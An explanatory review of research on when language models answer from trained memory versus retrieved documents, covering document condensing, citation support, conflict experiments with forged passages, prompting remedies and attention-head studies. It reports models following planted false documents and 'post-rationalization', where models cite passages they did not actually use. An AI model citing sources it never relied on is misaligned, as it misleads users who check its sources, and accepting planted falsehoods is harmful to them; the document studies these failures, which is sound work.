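# When language models answer from memory instead of the supplied documents, and how condensing documents affects answers and citations

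## How a model answers from supplied documents

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, at each step picking a likely continuation of the text so far. It learns which continuations are likely from training on an enormous body of text, and it learns many facts in the process. For example, a typical model completes "The capital of Hungary is" with "Budapest" without looking it up.

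Many products that use language models supply them with documents. A search assistant fetches web pages, and an office assistant opens the company's files. Users expect answers based on these documents, but the model may still answer from its training, and users can't tell the difference from the wording alone.

Memory, or parametric knowledge, is what a model learned in training and can state without a document. It is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Context is the text the model receives with the question, which in most of the research is a set of retrieved documents. A context–memory conflict occurs when the context supports one answer and memory supports another. An override occurs when the model gives the answer from memory despite this conflict.

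Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means finding documents for a question and giving them to a model to answer from. The term comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* by Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020). They joined a text-writing model to a searchable index of Wikipedia and, confusingly, also called the index a "non-parametric" memory.

### Who are the men's world champions?

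A model whose training ended in the spring of 2026 would answer from memory that Argentina are the men's football world champions, because Argentina had held the title since 2022. On 19 July 2026, Spain beat Argentina 1–0 in the final, as PBS News' *PHOTOS* (2026) reported. If the model is given a report of that match along with the question, the right answer is in its context and the outdated one is in its memory. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, use the same final to illustrate how a memorised fact becomes outdated.

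The question has to include the word "men's" because Spain won the women's tournament in 2023, so "Spain" would otherwise have been a defensible answer even before the men's final. Spain is the first country to hold both titles at once, according to FIFA's *Spain complete unprecedented global double* (2026).

### From question to cited answer

Before anyone asks a question, an indexing program splits the documents into chunks and stores them in searchable form. Lewis and colleagues, for example, split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of about 100 words each. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) divides a practical system into seven stages, from indexing to an answer with a citation for each claim. The stages most relevant to where an answer comes from are retrieving, condensing, reading and citing.

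Retrieval lets a model use information that was missing from its training. Every model has a cut-off, a date after which no new text went into its training. For OpenAI's GPT-5 it is September 2024. A model may also have patchy knowledge of some subjects from well before that date. Other material, such as a client's files or a product catalogue, was never in the training text at all, as Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*. A developer could train the model further on whatever is missing, but this requires access to the parameters, which many commercial models do not provide, and it can damage abilities the model already had. With retrieval, the developer can update the documents the system searches without changing the model. Lewis and colleagues updated their system's answers from the world leaders of 2016 to those of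 2018 by replacing its Wikipedia index with a later one.

The retriever scores chunks against the question by shared words or by closeness of meaning. Matching on words alone could miss a headline like "Torres strikes late to lift the trophy", which shares almost no words with a question about world champions. Systems therefore often retrieve many candidate passages, then use a reranker to put the most relevant ones first. The sample code in *Agentic Large Language Models* retrieves 200 candidates before reranking.

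Even ten passages make a long input, which is expensive to process. In the transformer, the design behind today's language models, each new token (a word or piece of a word) draws on all the tokens before it, so computation grows with the length of the text (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*). *RAGMark* (2026), a framework for benchmarking RAG systems, measures the waiting time before the first token, the time spent on the rest of the answer, and the energy used. To reduce the expense, an optional condenser, which is a model or program, shortens the documents before they reach the next model. *RECOMP* (Xu, Shi and Choi, 2023) also condenses documents because models often miss information in the middle of long inputs and can be confused by irrelevant passages.

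The reader is the model that writes the final answer. The system usually pastes the passages and the question into one prompt for it. The reader can still use its memory, because the same network that stores "Argentina" in its parameters also processes the report of Spain's win. An instruction such as "answer only from the documents" doesn't disable that memory, since it is also text in the prompt.

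Citations let users check an answer against its sources. A model that answers from memory cannot point to the passage behind its answer, but a RAG system can number the supplied passages and instruct the model to put a passage number after each statement. A user who doubts a statement can then open the cited document. In this common set-up, however, the model generates citation numbers the same way it generates every other token, so they are not a record of which passages influenced the wording.

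Some systems don't run these steps in a fixed order. In what Tang and colleagues call agentic RAG, the model decides during the task whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. This adds another reason the model may answer from memory. If it judges that it already knows the answer, it doesn't search, and the report of the final never enters the context. Tang and colleagues warn that models judge the limits of their own knowledge poorly.

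### How context and memory can relate

*Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four possible relations between a model's memory and the supplied documents, one of which is conflict. The football question can be adapted to fit each.

The context is supportive if it confirms what is in the model's memory. A 2024 encyclopedia article that lists Argentina as champions would be supportive, but both it and the memory would be out of date, so their agreement doesn't prove the answer is correct. The context is complementary if it adds a fact missing from memory. For example, a question might ask how many men's world titles the reigning champions have won. The match report identifies Spain as the reigning champions, memory supplies Spain's earlier title in 2010, and combining them gives the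 answer, two. The context is conflicting if it contradicts memory, as the report of the 2026 final does when the question is simply who the champions are. It is irrelevant if it doesn't help answer the question. An article about Spain's win in the 2023 women's tournament would be irrelevant to who the men's champions are, even if its wording closely matched the question.

Override can be observed only when memory and context support different answers, so many experiments create such conflicts. A typical test sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is London", was never true, whereas "Argentina are the champions", from the football case, was true and then became outdated. Fouilhé and colleagues note that one would usually want a model to follow the context when a fact has changed, but also to resist false information that someone has planted in its input. Whether override is a fault therefore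 depends on the document.

### Four ways to condense a document

Suppose the retrieved report consists of three sentences: "Spain beat Argentina 1–0 after extra time in Sunday's men's World Cup final. Substitute Ferran Torres got the goal. Argentina had been champions since 2022."

Extractive condensing keeps selected sentences word for word. Here it might keep "Spain beat Argentina 1–0 after extra time in Sunday's men's World Cup final" and drop the rest. The extractive condenser of Xu and colleagues converts the question and each sentence into vectors, which are lists of numbers. It scores each sentence by the inner product of its vector and the question's (multiply the numbers pairwise, then add the results) and keeps the sentences with the highest scores. It was trained to rank highest the sentences that help the reader produce the reference answer.

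Abstractive condensing rewrites the documents as a new, shorter text, such as "Torres's extra-time goal took the men's title from Argentina to Spain." Xu and colleagues had GPT-3.5, a large model, write summaries of retrieved documents, discarded those that did not help the reader, and trained a much smaller model to imitate the rest. They wanted summaries to be concise, effective and faithful to the documents, but they trained only for concision and effectiveness and checked faithfulness by hand afterwards. In principle, such training could produce a summary that leads to the right answer while misreporting its source. The condenser may also return nothing if the documents look unhelpful, and the reader must then answer from memory.

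Token pruning deletes single words or word pieces. The report might shrink to "Spain beat Argentina 1–0 extra time men's World Cup final. Torres goal." Li and colleagues describe one such program, LLMLingua, which uses a small language model to measure how predictable each token is and removes those that carry little information. However, deleting small words can change the meaning. Without "had been", the third sentence becomes "Argentina champions since 2022", which reads as a statement about the present.

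Summary vectors are lists of numbers that the model takes in place of text and that people cannot read. The three sentences might become a few of these vectors. *Adapting Language Models to Compress Contexts* (Chevalier, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term. Its method appends special tokens to a stretch of text, takes the model's internal output at those positions as the summary, and feeds it in ahead of the next stretch. In one set-up, 50 vectors stand for 2,048 tokens.

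Researchers often divide condensing methods into hard compression, which produces text, and soft compression, which produces numbers; *RAGOCR* (2026) is a recent paper that does so. Citations depend more on provenance, a record of which source passage each piece of condensed text came from. A program that copies whole sentences can easily keep this record. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026) treats abstractive condensers, which write new sentences, as providing no such record. A citation in the final answer then points to a sentence the condenser wrote, and a user who wants to check it has no link to the original passage.

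### Right, faithful and supported

Correctness, faithfulness to context and citation support are separate properties of an answer. Correctness is whether the answer matches the reference answer. Faithfulness to context is whether it agrees with the supplied documents, whether or not those documents are accurate. Citation support is whether the cited passage backs the statement. Researchers commonly score it as citation recall, the share of statements whose cited passages fully support them, and citation precision, the share of citations that contribute to that support. The football question shows how an answer can have some of these properties and lack others.

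| Supplied document | Answer and citation | Correct | Faithful to context | Supported by the cited passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True report of the 2026 final | "Spain", citing the report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Article on the 2023 women's title only; the model's training ran past the 2026 final | "Spain", from memory, citing the article | Yes | No | No |
| Forged report of an Argentine win in 2026 | "Argentina", citing the forgery | No | Yes | Yes |
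| True report of the 2026 final | "Argentina", with a working link to the report | No | No | No |

The last row shows an override in which the model cites a genuine page that contradicts its answer. The link works, so people will notice the contradiction only if they read the page. In the forgery case, the model did what it was supposed to do, and the fault lies with the document library.

Even in the first row, a model with training data from after the final could have produced "Spain" from memory and then cited the report because it fitted. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, also describe models answering first and then citing whatever passage looks close enough. Wallat and colleagues use the term "citation faithfulness"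 only when the model actually relied on the cited document. This is stricter than faithfulness to context, which compares the answer with the supplied text without considering whether the model used that text to produce it.

### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Tang and colleagues stress that a RAG system can answer correctly either because the model had already learned the fact or because the documents supplied it. Wrong answers are also ambiguous, since a score for the final answer does not show whether the reader model failed to use the evidence or the retriever never found it. Much of the research consists of ways to work around this ambiguity.

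In conflict experiments, researchers give the model a document that contradicts its memory, so the answer shows which source it used. These experiments can establish how often one source overrides the other under given conditions, but not whether the invented contradictions resemble those in real document collections. Researchers also use theory and measurements inside the network to study how the two sources compete while the model forms its answer. Others compare models to see whether size or training changes how much a model relies on each source, but two models seldom differ in only one respect.

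The simplest test of condensing is to ask a model the same questions with the full and the shortened documents and compare the answers. This test can miss lost evidence, because if the condenser drops the sentence about Spain's win but the model has memorized that fact, the score stays the same. One safeguard is to ask the questions without any documents, which shows what the model can answer from memory. Another is to remove or contradict the evidence and check whether the answer changes. Comparing the condensed text directly with its source shows only whether the condenser dropped or altered anything, but it doesn't require a model to answer questions.

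Citation measurements test whether a cited passage supports a statement. They often rely on an entailment model, which judges whether one text supports another, and they inherit its mistakes. Even when the passage supports the statement, the model may not have used it to produce the answer. Observations of assistants in use cover real questions and finished products, including any searching and condensing the company has built in. However, an outsider who finds a wrong answer with a genuine link usually cannot see what text the model received or what it would have answered without that text.

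## Experiments with documents that contradict what the model learned

In the basic conflict experiment, researchers ask a model a question without any document and record the answer. They then ask again with a document that supports a different answer, and count how often the model repeats its original answer and how often it gives the document's. For the football question, they could supply the true report of Spain's win, or a forged report of a win by Portugal, and see whether the model still answers "Argentina".

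Most researchers use deliberately falsified documents, because a program can make thousands of them from an existing set of questions. In those experiments the memorised answer is usually true and the document false, so an answer that follows the document is usually incorrect.

### Passages with a swapped name

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, altered passages that contained the answer to a question. Where the answer was a person, place, organisation, date or number, their program replaced every mention of it in the passage with another answer of the same kind from the same question set. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. Given this passage and asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

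Unlike in the basic procedure, they recorded the model's original answers with the unaltered passage supplied, and they kept only the questions it answered correctly. The model may have copied some of those answers from the passage instead of remembering them. But it can't have copied "Germany" from a passage that no longer mentions Germany, so memory is the likely source of the original answers it repeated after the swap.

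Their main measure is the memorisation ratio, the share of original answers among all answers that were either the original or the substitute:

memorisation ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substituted answers)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with altered passages, giving the original answer 30 times, the substituted answer 60 times and something else 10 times. The ratio is 30/90, or 0.33, because the calculation excludes the ten other answers. A model that gave 3 original answers, 6 substituted ones and 91 others would have the same ratio. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes that the ratio can also be close to zero because the model never knew the original answer, so a low value does not always mean that the document overrode something the model had learned.

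For these experiments, Longpre and colleagues further trained T5, a text-writing model, to answer questions from a single retrieved passage. After training on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia, the model gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. After training on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, the figure reached 75%. The model gave the original answer most often on questions from its training or similar ones.

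The models rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time, even the one trained on Natural Questions. Many answers therefore matched neither source, which suggests that the altered passages often confused the model. Some of these passages were clumsy, and human graders judged that the name fitted grammatically in 84% of the altered passages, compared with 98% of the originals.

The way a model is trained explains part of the result. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) repeated the test with a reader model trained to answer from many passages at once. Its memorisation ratio stayed below 3.6% on Natural Questions and below 8.5% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Reliance on memory rose when the retrieved passages contained the answer less often, probably because memorising an answer helps more during training than reading a passage that lacks it.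 When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training material, the model almost never gave the original answer, and its scores on an unfamiliar question set rose by 4% to 7%.

### Forged passages that hang together

When a name in a passage is swapped, the remaining text may still point to the old answer. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, give the example of a sentence that calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." They therefore had ChatGPT write complete new passages supporting the contradicting answer. One describes Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, with a royal palace.

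Xie and colleagues first had eight models answer the questions without documents and write out the background they remembered. They dropped questions that a model didn't answer, and questions on which it changed its answer after receiving its own background text as a document, since its memory was not firm. An entailment model checked that each passage supported its answer. The models then chose between the remembered answer, the contradicting answer and "uncertain".

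When the passages had swapped names, the models often kept the remembered answer, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2. With the newly written passages, they mostly switched to the passage's answer. The same models took both tests, so how the passages were made best explains the difference. On PopQA, a set of questions built from a database of facts, the memorisation ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4 when the prompt held two newly written passages and nothing else. None of the eight models exceeded 15.8%. On StrategyQA, where each yes-or-no question depends on several facts, the ratio varied more and reached 44.9% for one small model.

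Xie and colleagues then gave the models one passage supporting the remembered answer and one contradicting it. The ratio on PopQA rose to 43.0% for ChatGPT and 65.4% for GPT-4. They call this confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that agrees with what one already believes. A model that picked one of the two passages at random would score 50%, so the label fits GPT-4 better than ChatGPT. GPT-4's preference also held with one passage for its answer and two against, when it kept the answer about half the time.

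The order of the passages strongly affected some models' answers. For Llama2-7B, a small open model from Meta, the ratio was 33.3% when the passage that agreed with its memory came first and 82.8% when it came last. GPT-4's ratio changed by less than two percentage points. An experiment that used only one order could have found that Llama2-7B usually answers from memory or that it usually doesn't, depending on the order.

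### How sure the model is and how odd the document looks

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) altered facts in documents to make them anywhere from slightly wrong to absurd. Their 1,294 questions cover drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. For most numbers, they multiplied the true value by factors from 0.1 to 10. Changes to names ranged from slight (Bob Green to Rob Greene) to comical (Bob Green to Blob Lawnface).

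One question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. The source document gives 30 mg, but OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. The model switched to 45 mg when an altered document gave that dose, but stayed at 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. Across the question set, the further the altered value was from the truth, the less often the models adopted it.

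The model was also less likely to follow the document when it was more confident in its original answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer when it had no document. In the subject with the steepest trend, the model was 4.5 percentage points less likely to follow the document for each 10-point increase in that probability.

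Unlike most earlier experiments, *ClashEval* also includes questions where the document is right and the model's memory is wrong. The six models kept the memorised answer in only 4% to 7% of these cases. When the memory was right and the document wrong, GPT-4o adopted the false value 61% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 31%. The models therefore followed a wrong document much more often than they ignored a correct one. Wu and colleagues caution that they put far more errors into their documents than a real collection would contain, so these are not rates to expect in practice.

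Adding four related documents to the altered one reduced how often GPT-4o adopted the false value, from 58% to 38% in that comparison. But the extra text made correct documents less useful. Claude Opus gave the right answer from a correct document 90% of the time when it stood alone and 78% when it was one of five. Most of the answers that were no longer right matched neither the document nor the model's memory.

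### Real documents that correct the model

Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, used real documents instead of forged ones. They asked several models questions from six existing sets without supplying documents, and kept the questions that a model got wrong. They then removed cases in which the wrong answer did not contradict the passage, for instance because it was merely too broad. The remaining passages could correct a model's mistake, which is what developers usually want from retrieval.

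The models seldom repeated their original mistakes. Across the six question sets, Llama2-7B gave its old answer in 0.4% to 3.4% of cases, and Mixtral-8x7B, a larger open model from Mistral, did so in 0.1% to 6.2%. Llama2-7B misread the documents far more often than it repeated its old answer. On average, it gave the right answer 77.0% of the time and a new wrong answer 21.3% of the time.

In the few cases where the model answered from memory, that answer often appeared somewhere in the passage. One question was who headlined the Super Bowl 50 halftime show. The passage names Coldplay as the main act and Beyoncé as a guest, and the model's answer from memory was Beyoncé. For Llama2-7B, the old answer's presence in the passage raised the chance of an answer from memory by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the question set. Kortukov and colleagues call this parametric bias. The report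 of the 2026 final is such a passage because it has to name Argentina as the losing side.

The researchers edited the passages to test whether the old answer's presence caused the overrides. Blanking out the start of the old answer lowered Llama2-7B's override rate on Natural Questions from 1.4% to 0.7%. Adding the old answer after the passage, under the label "Unrelated text", raised the rate to 12.5% and lowered the share of correct answers from 79.6% to 70.1%.

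These conditions favour the document. Each prompt held a single passage that contained the right answer, which real retrieval can't guarantee. The questions were also limited to ones the model had answered wrongly from memory, and many of those answers may have been weak guesses.

### The same conflict under different instructions

Someone who asks for a summary of a mistaken article wants its claims, mistakes included, while someone who asks whether the article is right wants those claims checked against other knowledge. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) kept the conflict between passage and memory the same and varied the task. The models had to copy a sentence from a passage, answer from the passage alone, answer from memory alone, or report both views. A further task gave them two opposing passages and no instruction to prefer memory or context.

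The contradictions came in plausible and implausible versions. If a model's answer from memory was that ejected boulders caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible version would attribute them to the pull of Mars's gravity and the implausible version to an alien dance party.

Contradictions between the passage and the model's memory hardly affected copying, but they lowered scores on the other tasks. When told to answer from memory, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with its memory, 71.8% with one that contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% with one that contradicted it plausibly. When told to answer from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that matched its memory. Sun and colleagues also tried stronger and weaker instructions, which changed the scores but not the pattern.

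Memory can also distort the scoring of such experiments, because many researchers use a language model to grade the answers. In a check of 50 answers, GPT-4o agreed with a human grader less closely than two humans agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement). One test passage recommended motor oil for toothache. The model under test gave that answer, as the passage required, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was harmful. A grader that makes such errors would make models look less faithful to the supplied documents than they are.

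### When retrieval mixes true and false passages

*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) gave models three passages per question, of which none, one, two or all three were false. The 100 questions came from TruthfulQA, a collection about common misconceptions. The analysis covers only the questions that a model answered correctly without documents, and measures how often the model no longer gave the right answer once it had passages to read. Yigit-Sert calls this "parametric override", although the passages override the model's memory rather than the reverse.

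| False passages out of three | GPT-4o lost its correct answer | Llama-3.1-8B lost its correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

The top row is the baseline for the others. In it, GPT-4o lost more than a third of its correct answers when given supposedly clean passages. A program had picked these from Wikipedia by matching words, so some may have been incomplete or irrelevant. With three false passages, the loss was 19 points higher, at 56.8%. Quoting only that figure would overstate the effect of misinformation, because many of the losses also occur without it. The samples are also small, with 74 questions for GPT-4o and about 50 for Llama.

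*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set of 2,250 altered contexts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the true answer 63.0% of the time with an altered context, compared with 44.7% without any context. The altered text must have helped on some questions, presumably because it still contained useful clues, so a correct answer in this test is weak evidence that the model noticed the error. In a harsher test, where the context stated a popular misconception, accuracy fell to 15.0%.

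In *IRB* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions, frontier models that had the right answer in memory tended to use it when retrieval failed. This doesn't necessarily contradict these results, because *IRB* counts retrieval as failed if any necessary document is missing from the top five, even when nothing in the context states a false answer. A model that does well at ignoring unhelpful text may still accept a false statement.

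### Why some studies find stubborn models and others compliant ones

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that much of the disagreement comes from comparing different situations, and shows that the same model can appear to follow documents or to answer from memory depending on the prompt. It tested models on 450 PopQA questions with one-sentence false documents, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." When the prompt contained only the document and the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the document 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4% of the time.

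In another version, the conversation began with the question and the model's own answer. The next message was "New source disagrees", followed by the false sentence and the question again. Claude now followed the document 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Models kept their own answers more often when the subject was well known. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick adopted the false answer 84.6% of the time for obscure subjects and 53.8% for the most popular ones. Telling the models to use their own knowledge had an even larger effect, cutting the rate of false answers to between 6% and 71% across five models. The experiment can't show whether the earlier answer or the warning about disagreement made the models more resistant, because it introduced both together.

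The document itself is another cause. The single sentence about *Supercock* contains a false name, as do the passages of Longpre and colleagues, but it has no surrounding text that could reveal that the name is false. The table compares the main experiments. The figures in the last column are only roughly comparable, because Xie and colleagues report a memorisation ratio and the others report a share of all answers.

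| Experiment | Document | Questions kept | How often the model's own answer survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Real passage with a swapped name | Right with the unaltered passage | Up to 20% or 75%, depending on training |
| Xie and colleagues, PopQA | Two newly written passages | Firm memories, right or wrong | 1.7% to 15.8% |
| Wu and colleagues, false documents | Real text with a slightly or absurdly altered fact | Memory right | 21% to 59% |
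| Wu and colleagues, true documents | Unaltered text | Memory wrong | 4% to 7% |
| Kortukov and colleagues | Real passage | Memory wrong | 0.1% to 6.2% |
| Jeripity Venkata, document alone | One false sentence | Obscure to popular subjects | At most 2.4% for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini |

The results depend heavily on which questions an experiment keeps. The two experiments that kept only questions the model remembered wrongly found few cases where memory overrode the document. Wrong memories are often uncertain, which makes them easier for a document to override. The documents were also true, so they had no implausible values that could make a model less likely to use them. An experiment that keeps only correct, confident answers about famous subjects will find that the same model answers from memory more often.

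The number and order of documents also matter, as the results for GPT-4 and Llama2-7B showed, and so does the model's training. The T5 reader was trained on the same question sets that Longpre and colleagues used, while later experiments mostly tested general instruction-following assistants. A figure for how often models ignore documents means little without these details.

The results of Kortukov and colleagues and the true-document half of *ClashEval* are the closest match to ordinary retrieval, where a developer trusts the documents and uses them to fill gaps or correct errors in the model's knowledge. Override rates were in the low single digits in both. Neither study tested long prompts with many competing sources, and both used models from 2024 or earlier.

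### Changing the prompt

If a model relies too much on memory, the easiest remedy is to change the prompt. In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) present the document as somebody's opinion by putting the passage in quotation marks after the words "Bob said" and asking for the answer "in Bob's opinion". The reasoning is that a model can answer a factual question from memory, but needs the passage to answer a question about Bob's opinion.

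The test used Natural Questions with swapped names, and only questions that the model could answer without a passage. For GPT-3.5, the opinion prompt cut the memorisation ratio from 35.2% to 11.0%, and adding an instruction to read the text lowered it to 9.1%. Also adding worked examples with false passages and matching false answers lowered it to 3.0%. Ordinary examples with true passages raised the ratio for the plain prompt to 53.3%, perhaps because they can be answered from memory.

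Opinion prompts also helped when the passage did not contain the answer. On a small set of recent news questions, GPT-3.5 correctly chose "I don't know" for 30.6% of the unanswerable ones with the plain prompt and 87.8% with the opinion prompt and instruction. With unaltered passages, the remedy only slightly reduced the share of responses containing the right answer, from 92.1% to 90.5%.

Greater faithfulness to a document is harmful when the document is wrong. Every passage in the main test was false by design, so gains in faithfulness meant more false answers. The share of responses containing the false name rose from 59.0% with the plain prompt to 90.9% with the full combination. In one example, the model correctly remembered that Lady Gaga performed at the 2017 Super Bowl, but the opinion prompt made it answer "Bosco". Zhou and colleagues state that they assume a reliable context. The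 remedy works well under that assumption, but it would also make the model more likely to repeat a planted falsehood.

Sun and colleagues found that simply repeating the passage helped models answer from it about as much as adding an explanation of why the passage was right, or more. But when models had to report two opposing views, repeating one led them to omit the other. The share of errors in which a model gave only the contradicting answer rose from 23% to 48%.

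Other prompts push models towards answering from memory. Chen and colleagues told Gemini to use the context unless it conflicted with established facts, which raised accuracy on altered contexts from 63.0% to 73.5%. Accuracy reached 78.1% with a longer prompt that made the model write down the context's answer and its own, compare them, examine the premise behind any conflict and then decide. Most of the gain came from swapped names and logical contradictions, and neither prompt clearly helped with altered dates. The longer prompt raised the accuracy of three Claude models by only 2 to 5 points.

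A prompt that appeals to established facts carries the opposite risk from the opinion prompt. A model trained before July 2026 would have learned Argentina's title as an established fact, so it could treat the true report of Spain's win as an error. Chen and colleagues' tests of altered contexts can't reveal this risk, because the context in those tests is always wrong.

Wu and colleagues measured the trade-off with a method that needs no special prompt wording. They had each model answer with and without the document, then kept whichever answer had the higher probability relative to other answers of its kind. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4% because it adopted far fewer false values from the documents, but the rate at which it wrongly answered from memory also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%.

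## Theory and experiments on how memory and document compete inside the model

Wu and colleagues compared the probability of an answer with and without the document. This comparison also gives a formal account of context–memory conflict. In this account, memory and the document each shift the odds between two answers.

### Memory and document as odds

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. (It raises *e* to the power of each score, then divides by the total.) Running the model on the question alone gives each candidate answer a probability based on memory. Running it again with the document gives a second probability. In *Parameters vs. Context*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the two to separate the contributions of memory and the document:

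log P(answer with document) = log P(answer without document) + log [P(answer with document) ÷ P(answer without document)]

The first term on the right is memory's contribution, and the last is the document's. To compare two answers, subtract one answer's equation from the other's:

log-odds with document = log-odds from memory + shift in log-odds from the document

Adding the logarithms of odds is the same as multiplying the odds. To use invented numbers for the World Cup question, suppose a model's memory gives odds of 50 to 1 for Argentina over Spain, and the report of the final gives odds of 200 to 1 for Spain. The combined odds are 200 ÷ 50, or 4 to 1 for Spain (in natural logarithms, −3.9 + 5.3 = 1.4). If there are no other candidates, Spain has a probability of 80%. If the report were vaguer, perhaps because a condenser had dropped its clearest sentence, and gave odds of only 20 to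 1 for Spain, the combined odds would be 2.5 to 1 for Argentina, and the model would answer from memory despite the document.

The equation is true of any model, because it defines the document's contribution as whatever changed. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, gives what that contribution should be. Under that rule, a factor of 200 is correct only if such a report is 200 times as likely to appear if Spain won as if Argentina did. A match report from a major news organisation should therefore have a much larger factor than an anonymous post. The rule also predicts the *ClashEval* finding that models follow documents less when they are more confident in their own answers.

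Real models depart from the ideal in other respects. Sun and colleagues found that models followed a passage more when it was repeated, even though a second copy adds no evidence. Changing the order of two passages also adds no evidence, but it moved Llama2-7B from mostly dropping its remembered answer to mostly keeping it. Fouilhé and colleagues caused large shifts just by rewording the question.

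The odds from memory can also mislead, because they depend partly on how often the training text mentioned a subject. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models false statements about capital cities. The models kept the memorised capital more often for countries that appeared more often in training. Thousands of articles from 2022 to 2026 could similarly strengthen a model's memory of "Argentina", but none of them is evidence about a match played in July 2026.

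### Recall and copying in the network

A transformer holds a list of numbers for every token, called the residual stream, and each layer in turn adds its output to those numbers. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another, so they can copy a name from the document to where the model is writing its answer. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately, and many researchers regard them as the main store of learned facts. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final position into a score for each possible next token.

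Researchers test these roles in several ways. The logit lens applies the model's final conversion step to an earlier layer, which shows what word the model would produce if it stopped there. Head removal sets the output of an attention head to zero and measures how the answer changes. Activation steering adds a chosen list of numbers to the residual stream while the model is running. Removal and steering can show that something inside the network affects the answer because they change the network's state, whereas the logit lens only reads it.

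Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced recall and copying with prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" An attention head can copy "Rome" from the prompt, but "Paris" has to come from the model's parameters. In GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, they switched off one kind of component at a time across a few neighbouring layers. Switching off early feed-forward layers strongly affected the probability of the answer, but switching off late ones had little effect. Attention mattered most in the middle and late layers, where it brings information to the final position.

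They then stopped the final position from drawing on particular words. When the model was answering "Paris", blocking "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, as expected, while blocking "France" in the false sentence made "Paris" less likely. They attribute this to early feed-forward layers adding stored facts about France at the position of the word "France", and later attention heads carrying "Paris" from there to the end of the prompt. Attention heads therefore take part in recall as well as copying. Jin and colleagues call heads that favour the memorised answer "memory heads" and heads that favour the document's answer "context heads".

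In another test, the prompt contained both the true and the false statement. GPT-2 XL gave the true capital 97.6% of the time, which resembles the preference Xie and colleagues found in GPT-4 for evidence that agrees with its memory. But the blocking test indicated that GPT-2 XL was now copying the capital from the true statement instead of recalling it. So an answer that matches the model's memory may still have come from the document.

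### Changing individual heads

Yu and colleagues looked for attention heads that could control whether a model answered from memory or from the prompt. Their prompts paired 248 countries with the wrong capitals, as in "The capital of Poland is London". For each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b, a small open model, they calculated how much its output raised the score of the memorised capital relative to the false one. They then multiplied the output of one head that strongly favoured the memorised capital by −0.7, which reversed and weakened its effect. The share of answers that followed the false statement rose from 26% to 86%, and the share of memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%. Amplifying the same head was less effective, raising the share of memorised answers only to 50%.

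This head seems to help the model recall places rather than choose between memory and context. The words it promotes most strongly are largely geographical, and reversing it failed on CounterFact, a set of factual statements about many subjects. Both memorised answers and answers from the prompt became less common there, and more answers matched neither. Reversing the head therefore suppresses "Warsaw" without making the model generally more faithful to documents.

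Jin and colleagues removed groups of heads instead. To choose the heads, they replaced the false capital in the prompt with a marker for an unknown word, recorded each head's output, and inserted that output into an otherwise normal run. They counted a head as important if inserting its output changed the relative scores of the two answers. Across eight models, removing context heads raised the average share of memorised answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the average share of answers matching the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%.

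The heads the researchers found using questions about capitals also affected answers about official languages and continents, though sometimes much less. In GPT-2 XL, removing context heads raised the share of memorised answers from 59.2% to 97.9% for capitals, but only from 41.5% to 53.1% for continents. The researchers did not test whether removing heads damaged the model's other abilities, and they warn that the same heads may have other functions.

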